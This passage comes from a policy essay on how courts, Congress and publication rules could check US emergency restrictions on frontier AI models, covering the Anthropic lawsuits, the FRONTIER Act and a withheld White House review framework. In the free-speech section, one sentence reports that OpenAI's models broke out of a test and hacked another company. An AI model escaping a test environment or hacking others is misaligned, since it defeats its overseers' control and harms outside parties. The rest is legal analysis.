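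In the Washington case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit sided with the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the label that Hegseth had imposed under the other law. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military technology during a war. On 25 September the court rejected Anthropic's challenge, with one of the three judges dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

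Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Lin's ruling removes the wider bans, and the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from the purchases that the other law covers.

Each ruling has critics. Thayer, who had supported the government in the Washington case, agreed with Lin that national security can't end judicial review. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he also thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The trade group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

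These were disputes about what the government buys, and a buyer can normally choose its supplier. An order that stops a company from selling to customers other than the government should get less deference. Still, the D.C. Circuit would hear all appeals of final orders under the FRONTIER Act, and two of its judges have deferred to a minister's judgement about the risks of an AI model.

The cases also show how long review takes. Lin suspended the measures 17 days after the lawsuit was filed. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to refuse Anthropic's emergency request. Final rulings came after 171 days in California and 200 in Washington. If Anthropic had sued over the export letter on Monday 15 June and a judge had moved as quickly as Lin did, the ruling would have come on 2 July, two days after Lutnick withdrew the controls. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two, but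 many would hesitate to issue one when officials are warning of a cyberweapon.

### Three ways to involve a court

A new law could require the agency to go to court before it restricts a model, or let the developer sue afterwards. If the developer sues, the law could also require the judge to examine the facts more closely.

| | Agency must sue | FRONTIER Act | Faster review with closer scrutiny |
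|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the case | The agency | The developer | The developer |
| What the judge decides | Whether the agency has proved its case | Whether the agency's reasoning was acceptable | Whether the facts support the order |
| If the court is slow | The model stays available, or a provisional measure lapses | The restriction stays until it expires | The restriction stays, unless the law sets a deadline |
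| Main danger | A dangerous model returns by default | A mistaken order does its damage before review | A judge overrules better-informed specialists |

#### Making the agency sue

Anthropic's framework suggests, as one safeguard against overreach, that an agency could obtain remedies only by filing a lawsuit. If a catastrophic risk were imminent, the agency could impose a provisional measure, but the measure would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The framework doesn't propose a length for that period.

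Federal courts already use a similar rule. When a judge issues a restraining order without hearing the other side, the order normally expires after 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for another 14. If such a rule had applied to Fable 5 from 12 June, the government would have had until 26 June to bring Amazon's findings and a competent witness before a judge. That should have been enough time for an administration that believed it had "proof".

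Under this rule, the restriction ends if the court is too slow, which gives officials a good reason to prepare their case. But a dangerous model could also become available again because a judge was busy. For a hosted model, the law could allow one extension if the judge finds a serious case to answer. If the developer is about to publish the weights, the restriction should last until the judge rules, because publication during even a one-day lapse would be irreversible. The law would then need to set a firm deadline for the ruling.

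#### Review after a final order

The FRONTIER Act would send all challenges to final orders to the federal district court in Washington. The judge would have to set a schedule within 10 days of the filing and move as fast as possible, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. A single court would gain experience and avoid contradictory rulings like those Anthropic received, but its mistakes would apply nationwide until the D.C. Circuit corrected them.

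The judge could cancel an order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". This is the usual test for American agencies. Its best-known explanation comes from a 1983 Supreme Court case about car safety, in which officials had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts without explaining why they didn't simply require airbags. Under that ruling, an emergency order would fail if the Secretary:

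- relied on something Congress did not want considered, such as the company's politics;
- ignored an important part of the problem, such as whether the developer had already fixed the fault;
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, such as calling a filter useless after CAISI found that it worked;
- reached a conclusion too implausible to be a difference of expert opinion.

Under this test, judges review the agency's reasoning more than its result. Suppose the government's testers put the chance of a catastrophe at 3% and the developer's testers put it at 0.3%. If both used defensible methods, the judge would have to accept the government's figure, even if the developer's figure seemed more likely to be right. The Supreme Court has told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

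Judges defer much less to agencies on what a statute means. Since 2024 they have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of accepting any reasonable reading by an agency. A judge would therefore decide what makes a risk "material" or "impending", which the bill leaves unclear. A developer's best argument may often be about what these words mean rather than about its model.

The bill also makes it unusually hard to suspend a final order while the case continues. Courts normally suspend an order when the challenger will probably win and would otherwise suffer serious harm. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the judge may suspend an order only after determining that it is unlawful, which is the question the case is meant to settle. A developer can't ignore a final order and contest it later, because the bill bars courts from re-examining the order when the government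 sues to enforce it.

#### How an 18-day suspension would escape review

The bill bars every court from reviewing or suspending a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except for constitutional claims.

If Lutnick had used this power on 12 June and lifted the order on 30 June, as he did with the export controls, there would have been no final order, so no judge could have reviewed whether the jailbreak was dangerous or whether Lutnick had followed the bill's rules. If he had issued a final order on the last possible day, 27 July, and Anthropic had sued immediately, the court would have had until 6 August just to set a schedule.

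The exception is also narrower than it looks. It covers a claim that "this section, or the structure or authority of the Secretary" violates the Constitution. Anthropic won in California on a different kind of claim, that officials had used their powers to punish it for speaking. Read literally, the exception might not cover that claim, because the order would violate the Constitution rather than the statute. A judge would probably read the exception broadly enough to hear the claim anyway, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding "or any order issued under it".

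In some cases the bill would give developers slower access to court than export law does today. A company can now sue immediately to argue that Commerce has exceeded its statutory authority. Under the bill, a developer whose model was plainly below the computing threshold might have to wait up to 45 days to make that argument in court. Oddly, a Secretary who bypassed the bill and sent an export letter over an imminent catastrophic risk could face a lawsuit the next day, because the bill lets developers sue immediately over unauthorised restrictions.

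There is a reasonable case for some delay in court review, because on day 3 the evidence is thin, the official hearing hasn't taken place, and a judge who lifts the order by mistake may expose people to an attack. These reasons justify limiting what a judge can decide early on, but they don't justify barring review entirely. Congress could let the court quickly check whether the bill covers the model, whether the order contains the required reasons, and whether officials had grounds to skip the warning. A judge can settle these points from a few documents without estimating the chance of a cyberattack. The developer should also be able to challenge a provisional order after it ends, since the Secretary may use the same reasoning again.

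#### Looking harder at the facts

Anthropic's framework also mentions expedited judicial review but doesn't specify how closely the judge should examine the government's decision. Congress could require the government to prove the danger afresh in court. Freedom-of-information law already has a similar rule. When an agency refuses to release a document, the judge decides the matter anew and the agency has to justify the refusal. In national-security cases, however, judges give the agency's sworn statements so much weight that this review is often closer to ordinary deference. Judges might weaken a stricter standard for AI restrictions in the same way.

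The best solution may be for courts to review a restriction more strictly the longer it lasts. A judge could accept a plausible explanation for the first two weeks, require substantial evidence for a 90-day order, and require the government to show at each renewal that the risk is more likely than not large enough to meet the statutory threshold. The government wouldn't have to show that a catastrophe will probably happen. Stricter review over time makes sense because officials who still can't support their suspicion after three months of testing have much less excuse than they had on the first day.

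### Free speech

The retaliation claim that succeeded in California required only evidence that officials had punished a company for its opinions, so it did not depend on whether AI models are speech. A broader argument is that restricting a model restricts speech. Courts have considered similar arguments about software since the 1990s.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A California court held in 1996 that his code was speech, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1999 that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. But the appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so the 1999 opinion is not binding. In 2000 another appeals court also treated source code as protected, but said judges should consider what the code does.

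That qualification has mattered more than the principle. In 2001 a court upheld a ban on sharing a program that unlocks copy-protected DVDs, because the ban concerned the program's function, not its message. Courts have also rejected challenges to limits on files for 3D-printing guns and on exporting software that simulates nuclear reactors.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, applied these cases to frontier models. They expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are machine instructions that no person reads. They also expect courts to protect a model's answers as the speech of the person using it. That could make an order taking a hosted model offline harder for the government to defend, because the order would also stop millions of harmless answers.

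Judges are most hostile to a *prior restraint*, a government order that stops speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. One of its tests was whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

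Licensing rules face an easier test, and Mark and Scher think courts will probably uphold them for AI models. If the rules restrict speech, they need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal. Mark and Scher think secrecy rules for AI research, which would stop scientists from publishing, will be harder to defend. Scher works at MIRI, which wants strong limits on AI, so their optimism calls for some caution. But they point out weaknesses in their own case, including that some judges may find the loss of control over AI too abstract a danger. That objection is weaker now that OpenAI's models have broken out of a test and hacked another company.

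The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders do badly on these four requirements. The standard is vague, a restriction can last 45 days, courts mostly can't review it, and the government has to justify it only if the developer requests a hearing. The requirements come partly from a 1965 case about film censorship, in which the Supreme Court held that a censor must quickly either license a film or go to court to stop it. Requiring the agency to sue would therefore best protect a restriction against a free-speech challenge. If a court decided that an order targets what a model *does*, as with the DVD program, the government might not need these safeguards. Congress can't count on that ruling, because a rule against explaining how to make a pathogen looks a lot like a rule about content.

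For approval rules, Mark and Scher consider slow rulemaking a bigger obstacle than free speech. White House review of a draft can take up to 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and a second review can take another 90. Together these steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. If an agency skips a step without a good reason, a court can cancel the rule, but Congress can waive or shorten these steps in the statute.

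### Can judges weigh the technical evidence?

Judges regularly rule on unfamiliar science in cases about medicines, patents and pollution. Lin's ruling suggests that they can handle some questions about AI too. She had to determine whether a supplier could reach a model after installation. The sworn evidence on this was clear, but the question was easy because the government didn't dispute the answer. A disagreement over how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities would be much harder to resolve.

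Federal judges can appoint their own experts. In 1996, a judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the evidence on whether the implants caused disease. The scientists found no good evidence that the implants did, and their report helped end much of the litigation, but it took about two years. A court reviewing an AI order would need its experts within days, so it should keep a list of people who already have security clearance and no ties to a developer. CAISI's staff would be a poor choice because they work for the minister whose order is under review.

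Experts would help most where the judge has to decide the facts. But under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, the judge normally considers only the material that officials had when they acted. An expert could explain a test result, but generally couldn't run a new test to show that the government was wrong. If Congress wants judges to get independent technical advice, it has to let them use that advice when deciding a case.

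Some of the evidence will be secret, and section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no procedure for handling it. The right procedure depends on who must not see the evidence. A working jailbreak must be kept from the public, but the developer has to see it to fix it, so the court can close the hearing and seal the documents. Intelligence about a foreign group's plans may have to be kept from the developer too. American judges sometimes read such material alone, so nobody can point out mistakes in it. A better method is to let lawyers with security clearance see the material and argue about it without telling their client, as lawyers for prisoners at Guantanamo Bay have done. An AI developer's lawyers would also need an engineer with clearance, because a lawyer alone might not notice that a test used the wrong version of the model.

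Judges should also be sceptical of claims that secrecy is necessary. In the Bank Mellat case, the British government persuaded the UK Supreme Court to hold its first closed hearing. The judges then said the secret material had made no difference to their reasoning.

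## Publication, secrecy and protection against favouritism

A judge can examine secret evidence only if somebody sues, and a company that officials have favoured has no reason to sue. Its rivals might object, but only if they know about the favour. But publishing everything behind a restriction would sometimes give attackers the method that officials were trying to suppress.

This conflict is smaller than it looks, because the details that expose favouritism are mostly different from the ones that help an attacker:

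| Information | Use to an attacker | Use in spotting favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| The rules for restricting a model | Little | High |
| Which model, since when, and how it can return | Little once the model is offline | High |
| Test scores for the model and its rivals | Some | High |
| Which customers get early access | Some, because thieves learn whom to rob | High |
| A working jailbreak | Very high | Low |

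Officials can nearly always publish the rules and the basic facts of an order. They may have to give customer lists and detailed scores to Congress or a judge first. But the US government has kept even its rules secret.

### The framework the White House withheld

Executive Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August 2026 to design the voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that they met the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it.

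Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Various officials take part in each review, so no single office is responsible for it. The framework leaves out open models. This spares their developers a delay, but on safety grounds open models need review more than closed ones do, because nobody can recall published weights.

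In June, officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The test results in those reports would have helped outsiders judge whether officials were treating similar models alike.

Several groups have asked for the framework or for an explanation of it. In early August, five Democratic senators warned the administration that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off American ones (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the president to publish the framework, while accepting that there may be good reasons to withhold some portions (Americans for Responsible Innovation,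 *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that the White House mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings, although Forlini's sources say some smaller companies attended.

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know the scheme's legal basis, since the administration had set it up without new legislation (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon produced 132 pages. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), they revealed the framework only "very partly".

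On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the 30 records, 60 pages in all, that it withheld:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a draft executive order from May, the only record the government cited on its legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies that named the "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release.

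The earliest of those messages dates from 25 June, so officials were approving named customers five weeks before they finished writing the rules.

#### The administration's reasons

The government says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also says that the partner lists come from companies' confidential customer lists, that a 2015 cybersecurity law protects some of the information, and that the president and officials need confidential advice. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

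There is good reason to keep customers' names secret, because a foreign intelligence service could use a list of firms holding an unreleased hacking model to choose which networks to break into.

The arguments for withholding the whole framework are weaker. The national-security exemption protects only information that officials have properly classified. The executive order classifies the hacking test and its threshold but not the framework. In August a White House official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which suggests that at least some of the framework was unclassified then. Officials can classify it later, but a judge may well ask what changed to justify that.

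The claim about confidential advice has a similar problem. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of President Obama's unclassified directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it widely as policy. The White House has discussed this framework with private companies. It says that it can't separate out any part for release, which is hard to believe of seven pages of rules. It could black out the sensitive figures and release the rest.

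Information requests are also too slow to be the main safeguard. The backlog of requests reached a record high in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. A developer may have replaced its model by then. A law should therefore require officials to publish the rules without waiting for a request.

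### How secret decisions have worked elsewhere

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives two examples of what secrecy could hide. Officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats, or the president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. The think tank is a liberal critic of the administration, but it doesn't claim that either has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, the withheld messages would show whether officials chose the early customers fairly.

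There are still good reasons for secrecy. If the exact test were public, a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses the NSA worries about most. Companies may also report more problems if they trust officials to keep the details private.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has worked with classified evidence since 1978. Its judges decide whether the government may wiretap suspected foreign agents, usually after hearing only from the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four. He then sampled 29 other applications and found problems in every one, although the department later judged only two of the errors to be material. Secrecy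 kept the targets from correcting mistakes, but an inspector with full access could still find them. Since 2015 the law has also required the government to publish the court's important legal rulings as far as practicable, with the secret facts removed. Officials could treat the AI framework in the same way.

CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment, is a closer match because it makes decisions about companies. It publishes yearly statistics but keeps individual cases confidential. In 2023 it received 233 full notices and investigated 128, but outsiders can't tell from those totals whether it treated similar buyers alike. The committee couldn't agree whether to let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel, so the decision went to President Biden, who blocked the deal in January 2025. President Trump approved it five months later. By then Nippon had promised more investment and given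 the government a special share, which may justify the change. But both presidents had opposed the deal while campaigning, and the public can't see the evidence needed to judge how much politics mattered.

### Which text contains which safeguard

| Safeguard | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Publication of final orders, with justified redactions | FRONTIER Act |
| Notice to Congress within 3 days | FRONTIER Act |
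| A single federal procedure | FRONTIER Act, for imminent catastrophic risk only |
| Congressional override | Center for American Progress, as a possibility |
| Equal treatment of equally capable models | Not in the FRONTIER Act; Amodei asks more generally for protection against favouritism |
| Whistleblower protection | Anthropic's framework, California's SB 53 and the June draft of the federal bill, but not the July text |

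#### Publication and notice to Congress

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires the Commerce Secretary to publish every final emergency order, every renewal and every decision to lift an order. The Secretary may redact trade secrets, details of safeguards and anything that threatens public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material was redacted and why.

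The bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, which can last 45 days. If Lutnick had used one in June and lifted it after 18 days, he would have had to publish the decision lifting it but not the order. If he had let it lapse, he would not have had to publish anything. The bill doesn't forbid the developer from announcing the order, but a company negotiating to have it lifted may prefer to keep quiet.

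A short delay in publishing a provisional order can be justified when the model stays partly available, because a notice might point attackers to a flaw that still works. There is little reason to delay when the whole model is offline. The bill could require the Secretary to publish the model's name and the order's date and scope at once, or within two weeks if the flaw can still be exploited. The full reasons could follow when the order ends.

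Congress would learn more than the public. Within three days of any order, including a provisional one, the Secretary must send a copy and the basis for it to the two committees that handle commerce and the two judiciary committees. Secret details may go in a classified annex. The intelligence committees, which have the most practice with such material, are not included. The Secretary must also report every six months on all orders, hearings and lawsuits.

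Under these rules, it would be easier to detect that a company had been punished than that one had been favoured. Suppose that licensed verifiers warn the Secretary about two companies' models and the Secretary restricts only one. The public would see the order but not the other warning. State attorneys general can choose to receive the verifiers' reports and referrals, so one from another party might notice. But the public can't request the reports from the government, because the bill exempts them from the Freedom of Information Act, and the copies that developers publish may be redacted. The six-monthly report to Congress should therefore list the warnings that didn't lead to an order.

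#### Equal treatment

A duty of equal treatment would require officials to explain why they had restricted one model and left an equally capable one alone. In June the administration and Anthropic disagreed about whether rival models were equally dangerous. Officials could have settled much of that disagreement by running the same test on all the models and publishing the scores.

The comparison has to cover safeguards as well as raw ability. Suppose two models each solve 12 of 20 hacking tasks with their filters off. With the filters on, one solves 2 and the other solves 11. Restricting only the second would be fair. If the scores with filters on were 10 and 11, restricting only the second would look arbitrary, because one extra task could easily be luck. In an emergency, officials should be able to restrict the first dangerous model they find, then test its closest rivals within a few weeks.

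#### Congressional override

The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction no matter which legal power officials used to impose it. This would cover export-control letters as well as emergency orders.

But an override would rarely succeed. Under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can't cancel an official's decision by its vote alone. The president has to sign the measure, or two-thirds of each house must vote to overcome a veto. If every member voted, that would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales since the 1970s and has not used it to stop a sale, although the threat has led presidents to change some sales.

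The law could instead make a restriction end unless Congress votes to extend it. That would avoid the veto problem, but a dangerous model could return because Congress was deadlocked or in recess. This rule would make most sense for an order that has already lasted a year, because by then members would have had time to study the evidence. Congress can also play favourites, so a vote shouldn't replace review by a court.

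#### Whistleblowers

When officials do a favour in secret, only insiders can reveal it. An engineer may know that the company hid a bad test result, and a Commerce employee may know that a minister ignored such a result. The July bill's confidential channel takes only reports of safety incidents, so it doesn't cover favouritism. Federal employees already have some protection if they take classified concerns to an inspector general. Congress could give company staff a similar way to report misconduct without publishing anything dangerous.

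### Whether an official could avoid the exclusivity clause

These safeguards offer no protection if an official can restrict a model under another law. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting the model's development, deployment or internal use, and any action that broke it would be unenforceable. Another law could create an exception only by expressly referring to the section on emergency orders.

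The clause depends on the official's reason, which leaves several ways around it.

**Export control.** An official could keep an export letter outside the clause by saying that it was about foreigners obtaining the model, as Lutnick's later statements about "diversion" suggest. The official could also describe a smaller danger. If the official said that a model might cause $500 million in damage, the clause wouldn't apply, because the bill's threshold is $1 billion. The official could then send the letter with no hearing, expiry date or publication, although a final order on a model that threatened $2 billion in damage would include all three. Calling the danger distant would work less well, because the bill defines "imminent" loosely, which would help the developer here.

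The developer would also have to prove the official's real reason. It could point to emails, phone calls and the timing of the letter, but the government might withhold the best evidence as secret. The law could reverse this burden by presuming that any order against a named frontier model is based on catastrophic risk unless the government shows otherwise.

**Procurement.** The clause would probably not stop an agency from refusing to buy a model, and it shouldn't, because a buyer needs that freedom. Hegseth's February ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic reached far beyond the government's own purchases. But the clause would probably not stop a ban like that either, because the government said it feared interference by the company, not a catastrophe caused by the model. A separate rule could limit such bans to work done for the government.

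**Informal requests.** An official can also ask a company to hold back a model. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have required a permit without statutory authority, which makes a "voluntary" scheme attractive. The clause may cover a request backed by a threat, but making a request "unenforceable" changes little if the company has already agreed to it. The Supreme Court decided a similar case in 1963. A Rhode Island commission had sent booksellers lists of objectionable books and thanked them for their cooperation, and police officers then visited to see what they had done. The court held that this was censorship even though the commission had no power to ban a book.

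That case reached the court because four publishers sued. An AI company that depends on officials for its next release may never sue. Congress could require officials to record every request to delay, limit or withdraw a frontier model, along with the reason, and send the record to the same committees within three days. If officials asked one company to wait 30 days and its equally capable rival to wait five, the committees could see the difference without either company complaining.
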